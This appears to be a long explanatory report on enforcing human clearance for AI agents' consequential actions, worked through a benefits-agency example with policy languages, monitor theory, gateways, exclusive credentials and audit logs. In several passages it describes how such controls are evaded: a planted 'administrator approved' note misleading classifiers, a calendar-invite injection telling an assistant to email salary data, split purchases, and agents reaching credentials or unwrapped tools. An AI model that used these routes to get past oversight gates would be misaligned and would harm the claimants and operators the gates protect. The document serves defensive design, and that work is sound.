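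Cedar's designers chose to skip errors because otherwise one faulty policy added to a hundred good ones could make an application refuse every request. That is reasonable for a photo-sharing site. An operator with a clearance rule can make errors lead to refusal by putting the requirement inside the permission, as in the first version. Cedar also reports which policies failed, so the gate can treat any reported error as a refusal. Engineers can catch such mistakes earlier by checking their policies against a schema, which declares the fields that each request may contain.

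Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but a clearance rule needs a third result, "hold". The gate can work around this by rerunning a denied request as if a valid clearance were attached. If Cedar then allows the request, the gate holds the decision and sends it to a caseworker for clearance; otherwise it refuses the request. Other designs build the hold into the policy language. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the software company SuperAgentX AI, each evaluation returns a decision and a list of obligations, which can include human approval.

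Small errors can remain in a rule whatever language it is written in. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a tool that may issue refunds of "$500 or less", and then codes the condition as `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but the reverse error in a clearance rule would let every order exactly at the threshold through without review, and people who want to avoid a review tend to know the threshold.

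### What a gate can enforce in principle

Some rules are impossible for any gate to enforce, however well they are written. Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time, and can halt it before the next step, can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property forbids some bad event. Any run of the program that breaks the rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

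"No cut takes effect without prior clearance" is a safety property. It is violated the moment the payment system applies an uncleared cut, and a caseworker's approval an hour later doesn't undo the violation. The gate can detect an impending violation before the cut is applied, because the check depends only on whether clearance has already been given.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" because no delay, however long, breaks it. If a payment went out on Monday and nobody has confirmed it by Friday, the confirmation may still arrive on Saturday.

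Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, later described a more powerful monitor that can hold back actions and release them later, or insert actions of its own. Its output must always obey the rule (*soundness*), and it must not change the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed the rule (*transparency*). In their example, anyone who takes apples from a market must pay for them. The monitor holds back the taking until the payment arrives, then releases both together. They proved that such a monitor can enforce any property of finite runs by holding back all actions until the sequence as a whole is legal.

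That result depends on being able to hold an action back without anyone noticing. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a later passage in which Ligatti and his co-authors point out this limit themselves. A monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then cancel the email. If a supplier confirms only after the money has arrived, a monitor that holds the money until the supplier confirms will wait forever.

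AI agents take many actions of this kind, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can still enforce on them. Ray's gate must decide on each action before it happens, cannot undo it afterwards, and must never interfere with an agent that follows the rule. Such a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the actions so far and the facts it receives, whether the next action would break it. Ray gives "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" as an example of a rule the gate cannot enforce. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that would have complied.

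The theorem takes the facts as given, so if the payment records are wrong, the gate will still enforce the rule, but using the wrong records. Ray proves no separate theorem about sending actions to a human, but the agency doesn't need one because it can treat the clearance as one more event in the history. Its rule is then an ordinary safety property, which holds no matter how careful the caseworker was.

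An operator can often make an unenforceable rule enforceable by reversing the order of events. Suppose the agency wants every claimant who loses a payment to receive a letter explaining why. The rule "a letter must follow each cut" can be broken for months without anyone noticing. If the rule is instead "no cut takes effect until the letter has gone out", it is a safety property, and the gate can check it. The new rule is stricter, since it also delays cuts whose letters would have followed a day later. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original, but can also forbid acceptable behaviour. At the extreme, a gate that blocked all 20,000 decisions would never let through an uncleared cut, but it would also block every acceptable decision.

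Schneider shows that no monitor can enforce a deadline such as "a caseworker reviews every held cut within five days", because a monitor can stop the program but cannot stop time from passing. This is true even though the rule is technically a safety property, since it is violated at a definite moment, the end of the fifth day. The gate can instead attach a consequence to a missed deadline, for example that a cut lapses if nobody has cleared it in time.

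"The reviewer thought about it" fails for another reason. The gate sees that someone used a certain key to sign at 10:42, and thinking leaves no event for it to check. The agency could require that the file was open for at least two minutes, which is enforceable, but that is a rule about open files. (How to get a real review is a problem of staffing and design, which comes later.)

A monitor that watches only actual events also cannot exactly enforce some rules about discrimination. Whether a claimant's nationality influenced a cut depends on what the model would have decided for the same person with a different nationality. Schneider's proof covers this type of rule, which compares what happened with what could have happened. The agency has to test for discrimination of this kind separately, by running altered copies of cases through the model.

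### When the trigger needs judgement

So far the agency's trigger has been arithmetic. Suppose instead that its old case system records changes as free text, such as "award revised following new information", and a *classifier*, an AI model that sorts items into categories, has to identify the cuts. The classifier can miss a cut or label another kind of change as one.

If it misses 2% of the 800 weekly cuts, 16 people a week lose money without anyone having cleared the decision. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,200 decisions, caseworkers receive 960 false alarms along with the 784 real cuts. That is more than twice their former workload, and because over half of the cases they open need no clearance, they are likely to get used to clicking "approve" without checking.

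The misses are also hard to find afterwards, because they make up only about one in every 1,140 of the 18,256 decisions that went through without review. A supervisor who checked 100 of those decisions a week would find a missed cut roughly once every eleven weeks.

A classifier usually produces a score, and the gate holds everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cuts but also flags more harmless changes. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that for any given rate of misses, the information available to the gate fixes the lowest possible rate of false blocks. Neither a cleverer rule nor a committee of models can do better with the same information. The agency can choose how to balance misses against false blocks, or it can give the gate better information.

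Ray's measurements suggest how steep the curve can be. In one experiment, 23 models judged 132 short instructions from a security test for agents, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Ray set each model's threshold with a calibration method that guarantees the average miss rate will not exceed a chosen maximum if future cases resemble the sample. With the maximum at 10%, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. At that rate, the agency would have nearly 15,000 needless reviews a week.

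With the maximum at 5%, the method had every model block everything. This is partly because each calibration used only 17 or 18 attacks, and the method needs at least 19 examples to guarantee 5%, even with a model that misses none of them. The models also saw the instructions without any context, so the figures are a poor guide to how a classifier that can see a claimant's file would perform. An agency that wants a guarantee will still need many real, correctly labelled cuts to calibrate on.

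Planted text can mislead a classifier just as it can mislead the model. Ray added a short note to the models' input saying that an administrator had already approved the action. The share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

The agency also can't find out how a gate will perform just by scoring old logs, because an agent that meets a refusal does something else next. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a gate that used a small model as its judge. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate stopped 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it, and those 5 would not have appeared in a log from before the gate existed.

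These are reasons to use a trigger that the gate can compute from records. In the free-text case, the agency would do better to spend its money on having the gate read the payment schedule, which removes the guesswork, than on a better classifier. Where some judgement is unavoidable, a classifier can safely add decisions to the caseworkers' queue, but it should not be able to remove any that the gate's calculation has put there.

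### Scores and mandatory conditions

Vendors sometimes combine several warning signs into a single risk score, and the gate refuses an action once the score is high enough. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested how this affects rules that are supposed to be absolute. In the test, a coding agent proposed changes to files, and the score combined three warning signs: a change outside the permitted folders, a password or key in the text, and interference with the project's tests. These signs had weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 respectively, and the gate refused an action at a score of 0.6 or above. The weights and threshold came from an example in a vendor's published documentation.

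The score admitted 56 of the 63 constructed cases that the gate should have blocked, and all 24 cases that should have gone to a human. No single weight reaches 0.6, so the gate admits an action with one serious fault and stops it only when two faults occur together. If the agency scored its decisions this way, with a weight of 0.45 for a missing clearance, an uncleared cut that looked normal in every other way would take effect.

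The alternative is a strict rule that blocks the action if any condition fails or if the gate cannot check it. Zabolotnii's strict rule admitted none of the 63. It let through 7 of the 24 cases meant for human review at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved the detectors in response.

However, the score did just as well as the strict rule once Zabolotnii had tuned it in hindsight. With the best weights and a threshold of 0.05, the two agreed on every case. Zabolotnii proved that when each warning sign is either on or off, the two rules always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one sign is then enough for a refusal, just as it is under the strict rule.

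The remaining objection to scores is that they are easy to break by accident. Suppose the smallest weight and the threshold are both 0.25, and a manager raises the threshold to 0.30 because staff complain about false alarms. This makes one condition optional, but the new setting doesn't show which one. Under a strict rule, the manager would have had to delete the condition by name.

In Zabolotnii's most useful test, both the strict rule and the tuned score did worse. A model from OpenAI wrote 124 further cases after reading only the policy and a description of the conditions, not the gate's code. The strict rule and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 bad cases. Of those 35, two came from a fault in the test set-up, eleven contained dummy passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and six were of a kind that another check, absent from the test, was supposed to catch. That leaves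 16 real failures out of 62, or about a quarter. Seven were passwords in forms that the scanner did not recognise, for example inside a database address, and eight were unfamiliar ways of switching off tests.

All of these cases are synthetic and come from a single field, so the quarter is not a forecast for benefits or procurement. But in those fields too, a strict rule only determines what happens when a detector goes off, so it can't stop a problem that no detector checks for. The agency's gate compares payments from one payday to the next, and if no one has added a check for bank account numbers, it will let every change to them through.

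### Splitting a large decision into small ones

If a rule requires approval only for orders above EUR 5,000, an agent can buy a EUR 12,000 machine without approval by splitting the purchase into three orders of EUR 4,000. The agent may not be trying to avoid the rule, since the supplier may have quoted for the parts separately.

The usual remedy is a running total. Ray formalises it as a daily cap on what any one recipient can get. The gate allows a transfer only if *spent + v ≤ c*, where *spent* is what that recipient has already received that day, *v* is the new amount and *c* is the cap. With a cap of EUR 5,000, the first order for EUR 4,000 goes through. The second would bring the total to EUR 8,000, so the gate holds it.

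The owner has to choose which purchases to add up and over what period. A total for each supplier does not catch an agent that spreads its purchases across three suppliers, and a daily total does not catch one that spreads them over three days. A total that resets at midnight lets EUR 4,900 through at 23:55 and another EUR 4,900 ten minutes later, which a rolling 30-day total prevents. The owner also has to decide whether purchases that a person has cleared count towards the total. If they do, then after one approved order for EUR 8,000, every further order to that supplier in the next 30 days goes to a reviewer.

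The gate must check the total and add to it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it will check two orders that arrive together against the same old total and approve both. The total should also never decrease. If a cancelled order reduced it, an agent could order, cancel and order again, and a mistake in the cancellation records would allow more spending without anyone noticing.

The total also has to outlast the agent's session. Standard Cedar policies evaluate only the current request, so the gate must keep the total and pass it in as one of the facts. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events, for instance by requiring that an earlier action approved the same resource within a certain time. But the extension matches events recorded for one session, so a rule that relied on it alone would not count purchases the agent made in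 an earlier session.

The benefits agency avoids the problem because it requires clearance for every cut, however small. If it exempted cuts of up to £5 a week to save work, eight successive cuts could lower a claimant's weekly payment by £40 without clearance. It could prevent this by comparing each new payment with the last amount a caseworker cleared, instead of with the previous week's payment.

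### Rules that loosen with experience

Requiring clearance for every decision is expensive, and an operator may want to relax the rule once the system has performed well. If the agency extends its AI system to a new benefit, for example, it could loosen the rule in stages. A caseworker would clear each of the first 100 cuts before it takes effect, review the next 400 afterward, and then check a weekly sample. The agency could also confine the system to cuts below a fixed amount, which would limit the damage from a bad decision at any stage.

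Only the first stage is a clearance rule, because from the 101st cut onwards a claimant can wrongly lose money before any caseworker sees the decision.

The rule suits a gate well because its trigger is a counter. As with a running total, the rule would have to specify whether it counts claimants or cuts, and what happens to cut 101 while the caseworker is still considering cut 98.

If the caseworkers found no errors in the first 100 cuts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 500 cuts without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that later cases resemble the earlier ones and that the AI stays the same. If the agency replaces the underlying model after cut 300, the first 300 results come from a different system, so a careful rule would reset the counter to zero. It would also include a condition for moving the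 system back a stage, such as two wrong cuts in one weekly sample.

Someone also has to control the move from one stage to the next. Zabolotnii's fixed principle is that no learned component may change the limits of its own authority. By the same reasoning, the agency's AI system could supply figures to support loosening the rule for, say, cuts under £2, but the owner would have to make the change.

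### Testing the rule before it goes live

Programmers normally test software with examples, which can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. Policy languages like Cedar allow a check that covers every possible request. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that translates policies into logical formulas for an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether a formula can ever be true. The agency could use it to check whether its policy would ever permit a request to lower a payment without valid clearance. If the solver finds such a request, it can produce it as a counterexample. If it finds none, no such request exists for any amount or claimant.

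Policy analysis is especially useful after changes. Cedar allows an action if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it, so another team could add "administrators may change any award" and undo the clearance rule without touching it. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the AWS service analyses each new policy together with all the existing ones and, in strict mode, rejects the policy if the analysis finds a problem. The same technique can confirm that a tidied-up set of policies permits exactly what the old set did.

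Such analysis is possible because Cedar is deliberately limited. Ray proves that if a language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can decide in general whether a given rule will ever block anything. A program can decide this if the counters only go up and the language meets some further restrictions, which is a second reason to use running totals that never fall.

The solver checks the policy as written, which may not be what the owner meant. This matters more now that AI models draft policies. AWS lets people describe a rule in ordinary English, has a model turn it into Cedar, and uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. But a draft that says "EUR 5,000 or over" instead of "over EUR 5,000" is still consistent, and only the owner can say that it is wrong. One way to catch such errors is to show the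 owner cases on either side of each boundary, such as orders for EUR 5,000.00 and EUR 5,000.01, and ask which should wait.

The agency could next test the rule on last month's 80,000 decisions and compare those it would have held with the roughly 3,200 cuts in the payment records. If the rule would have held only 2,900 of those cuts, someone should look at the roughly 300 it missed, which may all be suspensions or come from one batch job.

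After that, the gate can run on live decisions without blocking them. The AWS service has a LOG_ONLY setting for this. The logs show how many decisions the rule would hold on a busy Monday and whether the facts it needs arrive in time. Uncleared cuts still take effect in this mode, so the caseworkers have to keep working as before until somebody switches the setting to ENFORCE.

The test cases should also come from someone who did not write the rule. Once corrected, Zabolotnii's gate let through none of the bad cases that its author had collected, but about a quarter of the relevant ones that the OpenAI model wrote. The agency could give its policy, without the code, to a few experienced caseworkers, who know which screens have gone unchecked for years, and ask them to reduce a test claimant's income without triggering a hold.

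## Placing the gate where decisions cannot go round it

Some of the screens those caseworkers try may write to the payment database without contacting the gate. Rewriting the rule will not help with these screens, because the gate can only check decisions that reach it.

The agency could put its gate in any of four places. It could run the gate inside the AI agent's program, or as a gateway between the agent and its tools. It could give the gate the only working password to the payment database, or make the payment system check each clearance itself. Each option protects better than the one before it, and the cost rises in roughly the same order.

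A gate near the model has more information about the task but less power to stop an action, a trade-off Surapani and colleagues found throughout the designs they surveyed. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A gate beside the model can block the proposed email, but not if a second agent sends it by another route. Every email passes through a gate at the mail service, but that gate receives only a valid access token and an outside address, so it has to refuse all outside mail or let this message through.

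The benefits rule largely avoids this problem because the gate needs only the payment records and the caseworker's signature, both of which it can check beside the database. A trigger that depended on the conversation, such as "hold any cut that the claimant did not ask for", would need a gate closer to the model.

### Inside the agent's program

Most agents run on a framework, a library that sends text to the model, reads the reply and calls whichever tool the reply names. Frameworks offer *hooks*, points where a developer can attach extra code. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for gates on AI agents. It lists several hooks, including a callback in the framework LangChain that runs as a tool starts and wrappers around the tools in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The gate's code compares the proposed change with the rule and calls the tool only if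 the rule allows it.

Some platforms can pause an agent before it acts. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a developer can require *user confirmation* for a function. The platform pauses before running the function and sends its name and parameter values to the application, which asks a person to answer yes or no. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* also describes *return of control*, in which the platform hands the function call to the application, which decides what to do with it. Return of control gives more protection if the agent's own account has no permission to make the change, because only the application can make it.

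A hook is useful as a gate only if it runs before the action and can stop it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) makes the same distinction for Linux, where a monitor can block some events but only observe others. Galletta's compiler rejects any policy that would block an event the monitor can only observe. Agent developers usually have to make this check by hand. A callback that runs when a tool finishes can log a cut, but by then the cut is already in the database.

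Hooks stop ordinary mistakes by a model that uses its tools as intended, but they don't cover a tool that a developer adds and forgets to wrap. If the agent can write and run its own code, that code may find the database password, which is stored in the same program. Anyone who can change the agent's code can also remove the hook. The nightly batch job never passes through the hook at all. Coverage can also vary between frameworks. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), which describes a governance layer for several kinds of agent system, lists uneven and sometimes partial enforcement among its limitations.

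In return, the gate has access to the user's original request, the whole conversation and the agent's memory, and it adds little delay. The main burden is upkeep, because a new version of the framework can break the connection. Hooks are a sensible choice for a trial on test data, for actions that are easy to undo, or as an early filter in front of a stronger gate.

### A gateway between the agent and its tools

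A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards those the rule permits. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format that includes the tool's name and parameters. One gateway can therefore check calls to many different tools, and the developer only has to change the address the agent sends them to. Amazon's policy service for agents is one such gateway, and it checks tool calls against Cedar rules.

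The gateway runs outside the agent, so a faulty or manipulated agent can't simply skip the check in its own code. But the gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. Errico's list of what a gateway misses includes web requests outside the protocol, direct database connections, local files and operating-system commands. The agency therefore has to block every other connection from the agent's machine to the payment system.

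It can do this with a firewall, or in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Linux lets administrators load small programs into the kernel using eBPF, and some of these can refuse a connection before it opens. Errico rates kernel monitors as the hardest to bypass, followed by gateways and then hooks, although these ratings are judgements, not test results. A kernel monitor can't replace the gateway, because it detects only that a program sent encrypted data to the payment server, not whether that data was a cut, a rise or a new address. Galletta also assumes that attackers do not try to evade the policy, for example by spreading their steps over several processes.

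The batch job, the administrators and the software vendor's support staff still have their own passwords, even if the agent can reach nothing except the gateway. The agency's network staff can also open a new connection for the agent. A gateway makes most sense when the agent is the only program that can make these decisions, or when the operator needs a barrier quickly and cannot yet change the systems behind it.

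An operator that rents an agent running on a vendor's computers has fewer options, because it controls neither the agent's code nor the network. The vendor may offer a hook that calls the operator's own policy service before each action, but the operator has to trust the vendor to call it every time. If the vendor offers no hook, Errico recommends enforcing the rule at the tools that the operator exposes to the agent. The agency can do this with any agent, because it controls its own payment database.

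### The only working credential

A *credential* is a password, key or token that a system requires before it accepts a command. Suppose the payment database accepts changes from only one account, and only the gate holds that account's credential. If the agent found the database's address and sent a correctly formed command to stop a payment by a route the agency had not foreseen, the database would still refuse it. It would also refuse changes from the batch job and the vendor's support tool. The agency does not have to foresee every route, because a command sent by any route needs the credential to take effect.

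A list of blocked connections gives weaker protection than an exclusive credential, because any route the engineers leave off the list stays open. With an exclusive credential, a program they forgot stops working, and its users complain.

The gate should make the change itself and never give the agent the credential. If it handed over the database password after an approved cut, the agent could use it to make the next cut without approval. Errico's alternative is to issue a narrow credential for each action. The gate must also check the clearance each time, because otherwise the agent could make unapproved cuts without the password by sending them to the gate.

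Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, prove that an exclusive credential can also make an operator's records complete. In their design, a planner proposes actions, a gateway allows or denies them, an *effector* makes the changes, and a recorder keeps a signed log. Their lemma has four conditions:

1. Only the effector's credentials can make a lasting change.
2. Before each change, the effector sends an entry to the recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement.
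3. No other credentials can make a lasting change.
4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Under these conditions, every change *m* has a log entry *e* such that *Seal(e) < Commit(m)*, meaning the recorder sealed the entry before the change took effect. This follows because the change must have gone through the effector (conditions 1 and 3), and the effector must first have received an acknowledgement (condition 2) that nobody can have forged (condition 4).

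This makes the auditor's job much easier, because they can look up which accounts have permission to write to the database instead of searching a log for missing entries. If only the effector's account has permission, and the effector logs every change before making it, the log has no gaps.

The lemma is about records and does not by itself enforce clearance. An effector that logged every cut but checked none of them would still satisfy all four conditions. Rhodes and Kang therefore separately require every action with an effect to pass through exactly one authoritative gateway decision.

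A leaked credential breaks the lemma, and stronger cryptography does not help. Rhodes and Kang calculate an upper limit on the chance that an attacker can get a rule-breaking run past their checks. In simplified form, it is

*negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock*.

The first term covers forged signatures and colliding hashes, and becomes negligible with long enough keys. *ε_tc* is the chance that a change goes unlogged, for instance because someone used a leaked password. The other two terms cover undeclared inputs and a faulty clock. Longer keys do not reduce the last three terms, which depend on how carefully the operator runs its systems.

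Rhodes and Kang's prototype, which ran on a single ordinary computer, added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. This raised the time for the smallest task from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds (65.9%), and the time for a batch of 50 parallel tasks from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds (4.4%). At 2.7 milliseconds per decision, the agency's 20,000 weekly decisions would take an extra 54 seconds in total.

A real system would probably be slower because it would have more rules and run on several machines. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checks on task scope and delegated authority may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Even at 200 milliseconds per decision, the delays would total little more than an hour over the agency's week.

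Rhodes and Kang also tested attacks on the prototype. In 10,000 trials the effector wrote without a gateway decision, and in another 10,000 someone had tampered with the log. The checker rejected all 20,000, as designed. But it could reject the uncleared writes only because they appeared in the log. Protection against unlogged writes depends on the operator meeting the lemma's four conditions.

The larger drawback for the agency is that every decision now depends on the gate, including the 19,200 a week that need no clearance. If the gate breaks down, claimants wait for increases and new awards too, and managers will be tempted to hand out the old password. The agency can reduce that temptation by creating a second account that can raise a payment but never lower one, as long as the database itself enforces the limit.

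An exclusive credential is a sensible default for consequential decisions, because the operator only has to change who may write to the executor, without changing its software. People who administer the database or the gate can still bypass this control.

### A check in the executor itself

The payment system can also verify the caseworker's signature itself before it lowers a payment, though the gate still collects the clearance. An intruder who took over the gate and its credential could then request cuts, but the payment system would reject them because the intruder couldn't produce the caseworkers' signatures.

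Many databases allow this without completely rewriting the applications that use them. The agency removes everyone's permission to write directly to the payments table. It leaves one *stored procedure*, a small program inside the database, which compares the old and new payment schedules, checks the signature if any payment falls, and then makes the change.

Whoever controls the payment system can still bypass the check, for example by replacing the stored procedure. The agency also has to modify and retest a system that people depend on for their rent, and the supplier may charge a lot for the work or refuse to do it. The expense is easiest to justify when a wrong decision is hard to undo or when many programs write to the same executor.

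Having the executor check signatures is also worthwhile when the executor and the gate belong to different organisations. If the finance ministry runs the payment system and checks the signatures, the agency's managers can't clear a backlog of cuts by switching off their own gate.

### Three classes of enforcement

A supplier could call any of these arrangements "enforced human approval". *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes the EMILIA Protocol, a scheme for signed approvals that divides deployments into three classes.

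| Class | What happens to an unapproved action | Who can bypass the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution ("strong") | The system that would carry it out checks for approval and refuses | Only someone who controls that system |
| Gated middleware ("standard") | A layer between the agent and the credential stops it | An operator who controls the code |
| Evidence only ("basic") | It goes ahead, and any receipts are for audit | There is no gate to bypass |

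Operators must state their deployment class in every receipt and must not claim a stronger one in marketing or compliance statements. By this wording, a service with the only database password is still gated middleware if the database doesn't check the approval itself. Schrock says the ban on overstating the class exists because people often confuse a proof about the protocol with a proof that nobody can bypass a particular deployment. The protocol's mathematical models show that no action can skip approval within the modelled system, but they do not cover deployments in a weaker class.

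The classes are a useful vocabulary, but nobody has to use them. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an adopted standard and expires on 7 January 2027. The company's reference software does not yet write the class into its receipts, and even when it does, the class will be self-reported by the operator.

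### Permissive action links on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the US government fitted some of its nuclear weapons with locks to prevent unauthorised use. It had stationed many of them with NATO forces in Europe, where it had relied largely on orders and on American custodial officers. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit the locks.

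In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks, known as *permissive action links*, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes an analysis by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The main device was an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work, so even a soldier who ignored orders would have needed the number. Wiesner estimated that the programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

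Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

He expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a lone individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. But the locks could not fully protect a seized weapon until engineers developed a way for it to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass them. The threats to the benefits agency's gate also vary in how hard they are to stop, from a model's mistake to an operator that owns the machine.

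Bellovin (2004), *The secret code is 00000000*, distinguishes permissive action links, which are locks inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, from "use control systems", which regulate the missile that carries it. A lock on the missile does not protect a warhead that someone has removed, just as a gateway does not protect a database that other programs can reach directly.

A lock's protection also depends on who has the code. Wiesner noted that the authorities could release the code to the American custodian in the field, which would return control to what it had been before. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable a Minuteman missile.

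Bellovin accepts Blair's account but notes that it concerns use control on the missiles, not permissive action links. It did not surprise him, because the Pentagon worried that a malfunction would stop it from using its weapons in a war. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted the military. The generals also had the codes for the domestic missiles, so the locks restrained only the launch crews below them. A benefits manager with 3,000 benefit cuts on hold may feel a much milder version of the Pentagon's worry, and may also have the authority to give out the password.

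### Every route to the payment database

The gate's credential is exclusive only if nobody else has one that works. The agency's engineers should start with the database's own list of accounts that can write to it, because diagrams of the system often leave out later additions. They can then look up which account made each of last month's changes. Their list might look like this:

| Route | How it could cut a payment | How to close or gate it |
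|---|---|---|
| The AI system's account | Writes its own decisions | Remove write permission and let it send proposals to the gate only |
| Nightly and month-end jobs | Apply deductions or end dates in bulk | Send each change through the gate |
| Manual entry by caseworkers | A caseworker types in what the AI recommended | Require a signed clearance for every cut, whoever proposed it |
| Administrator accounts | Edit any record | Remove everyday write access; for repairs, require two people and a time limit |
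| The vendor's support tools | Change data during maintenance | Keep the account disabled, and open it for supervised sessions |
| Reporting and analysis tools | Write with permissions that they never needed | Make them read-only |
| Tables of rates and rules | One edit lowers thousands of payments | Calculate the effect on each claimant before the edit takes effect |
| Restored backups | Bring back an older, lower amount | Compare all payments before and after the restoration |
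| The payment file sent to the bank | Someone alters it after it leaves the database | Compare it with the cleared awards before release |

When a caseworker decides on her own to stop a payment and enters the change manually, the clearance rule does not strictly apply, because the decision is not automated. But the payment system can't distinguish her own decision from one she copied from the AI's screen. If manual entries were exempt, a supervisor in a hurry could have staff retype the model's output. Requiring a signature for every cut, including those entered manually, prevents this and adds little work, since the caseworker is already looking at the case.

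The rate tables are easy to overlook because editing one doesn't change any claimant's record. A gate that checks only changes to individual awards would let the edit through, and payments could fall for thousands of people on the next payday. Some edits apply a new law, and the agency may decide that they need a different kind of approval. The owner of the clearance rule should make that choice openly and write a separate rule for it.

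Once every route has an owner and a plan, the agency can change the database password, first on a test copy. Anything that stops working is a route that the list missed. After the change goes live, a daily comparison of payment cuts in the database with those the gate let through can catch any remaining bypasses. If payments fell for 160 people on Tuesday and the gate let through only 157 cuts, three cuts got in some other way, and someone has to find out how. The comparison detects a bypass only after it happens, so it can supplement the exclusive credential but not replace it.

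### Old systems that cannot check anything

The agency's payment software may be forty years old, with a single account that all its users share, and may accept any command from anyone who logs in. No one can add a signature check to such a system at reasonable cost, and perhaps nobody still working at the agency fully understands it.

Wiesner had a similar problem with some bombs that could not easily take the new electromechanical lock. He proposed putting a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug until engineers developed something better.

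The agency can do the same by putting the old system on a separate network that only the gate's machine can reach, and then changing the shared password to one that only the gate has. The old system still checks nothing, but no other program can send it a command. The caseworkers' screens and the batch jobs now have to go through the gate as well, and changing them takes the most work.

If even that is impossible, the agency may be able to place a gate later in the process. A cut entered on Monday, for example, doesn't reduce what the claimant receives until Friday, when the agency sends its payment file to the bank. On Thursday night, a small program could compare the file with the previous one and check for a clearance wherever an amount has fallen or a claimant is missing. For any uncleared cut, it should restore the previous amount rather than hold the payment, which would leave the claimant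 unpaid.

In Schrock's terms, isolating the old system is gated middleware. So is checking the payment file, unless the bank or another executor verifies the clearances itself. If the agency can do neither and only compares records after payday, it has evidence of what happened but no gate on the old system.

### Who may change the gate

Anyone who can edit the gate can bypass it without touching the database. Errico says an operator must secure the gate, its store of rules and the process for writing those rules as critical infrastructure, because an attacker who compromises the gate defeats every guarantee. The agency also has to protect the gate's credential, the database's list of permissions and the firewall settings. Even a tiny change can be dangerous, such as changing one setting in Amazon's policy service from ENFORCE to LOG_ONLY, which would switch off the barrier while the logs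 continued to fill up normally.

The agency can treat a change to the gate much as it treats a cut, with one person proposing it and others approving it before it takes effect. The owner of the clearance rule should confirm what the change means for claimants, and an engineer from another team should check the code. The system that installs new versions can refuse any that either of them hasn't signed. The agency must also protect that system, since anyone who controls it could install anything.

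The AI system that makes the benefit decisions should have no access to any of this. If the agency uses a coding agent to maintain its software, the agent may suggest changes to the gate but should not be able to approve or install them. The team that runs the AI system shouldn't be able to either, because that team will hear most of the complaints about delays.

Standing approvals are a less obvious way to change the rule. In some systems, a reviewer can approve a type of action once, and matching actions then go ahead without further review. AWS advises limiting each such approval to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource. It also warns against approving all future operations of a type, because this removes human oversight from all of them. The agency's gate should not offer even narrow standing approvals for cuts, since each cut needs its own clearance.

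Requiring two signatures protects against a careless engineer or a single dishonest one. It protects much less against the agency's senior managers, who can appoint both signatories or order staff to build a second route to the database. If another body, such as the finance ministry, controlled the database's list of accounts, the managers would need outside help to bypass the gate.

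## Holding a decision and tying the clearance to it

Once every cut has to pass the gate, the gate must be able to hold a cut for hours or days and then match the caseworker's answer to it. The caseworker may never answer, or the cut that reaches the payment system may not be the one the caseworker approved.

### From requested to carried out

The August 2026 revision of Schrock's EMILIA draft moves every request for approval through a fixed set of states. At the benefits agency they would look like this:

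| State | What has happened to the cut | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The gate holds it and has asked for clearance | Partly approved, approved, denied or expired |
| Partly approved | One caseworker has signed, but the rule requires two | Approved, denied or expired |
| Approved | Every required caseworker has signed | Carried out or expired |
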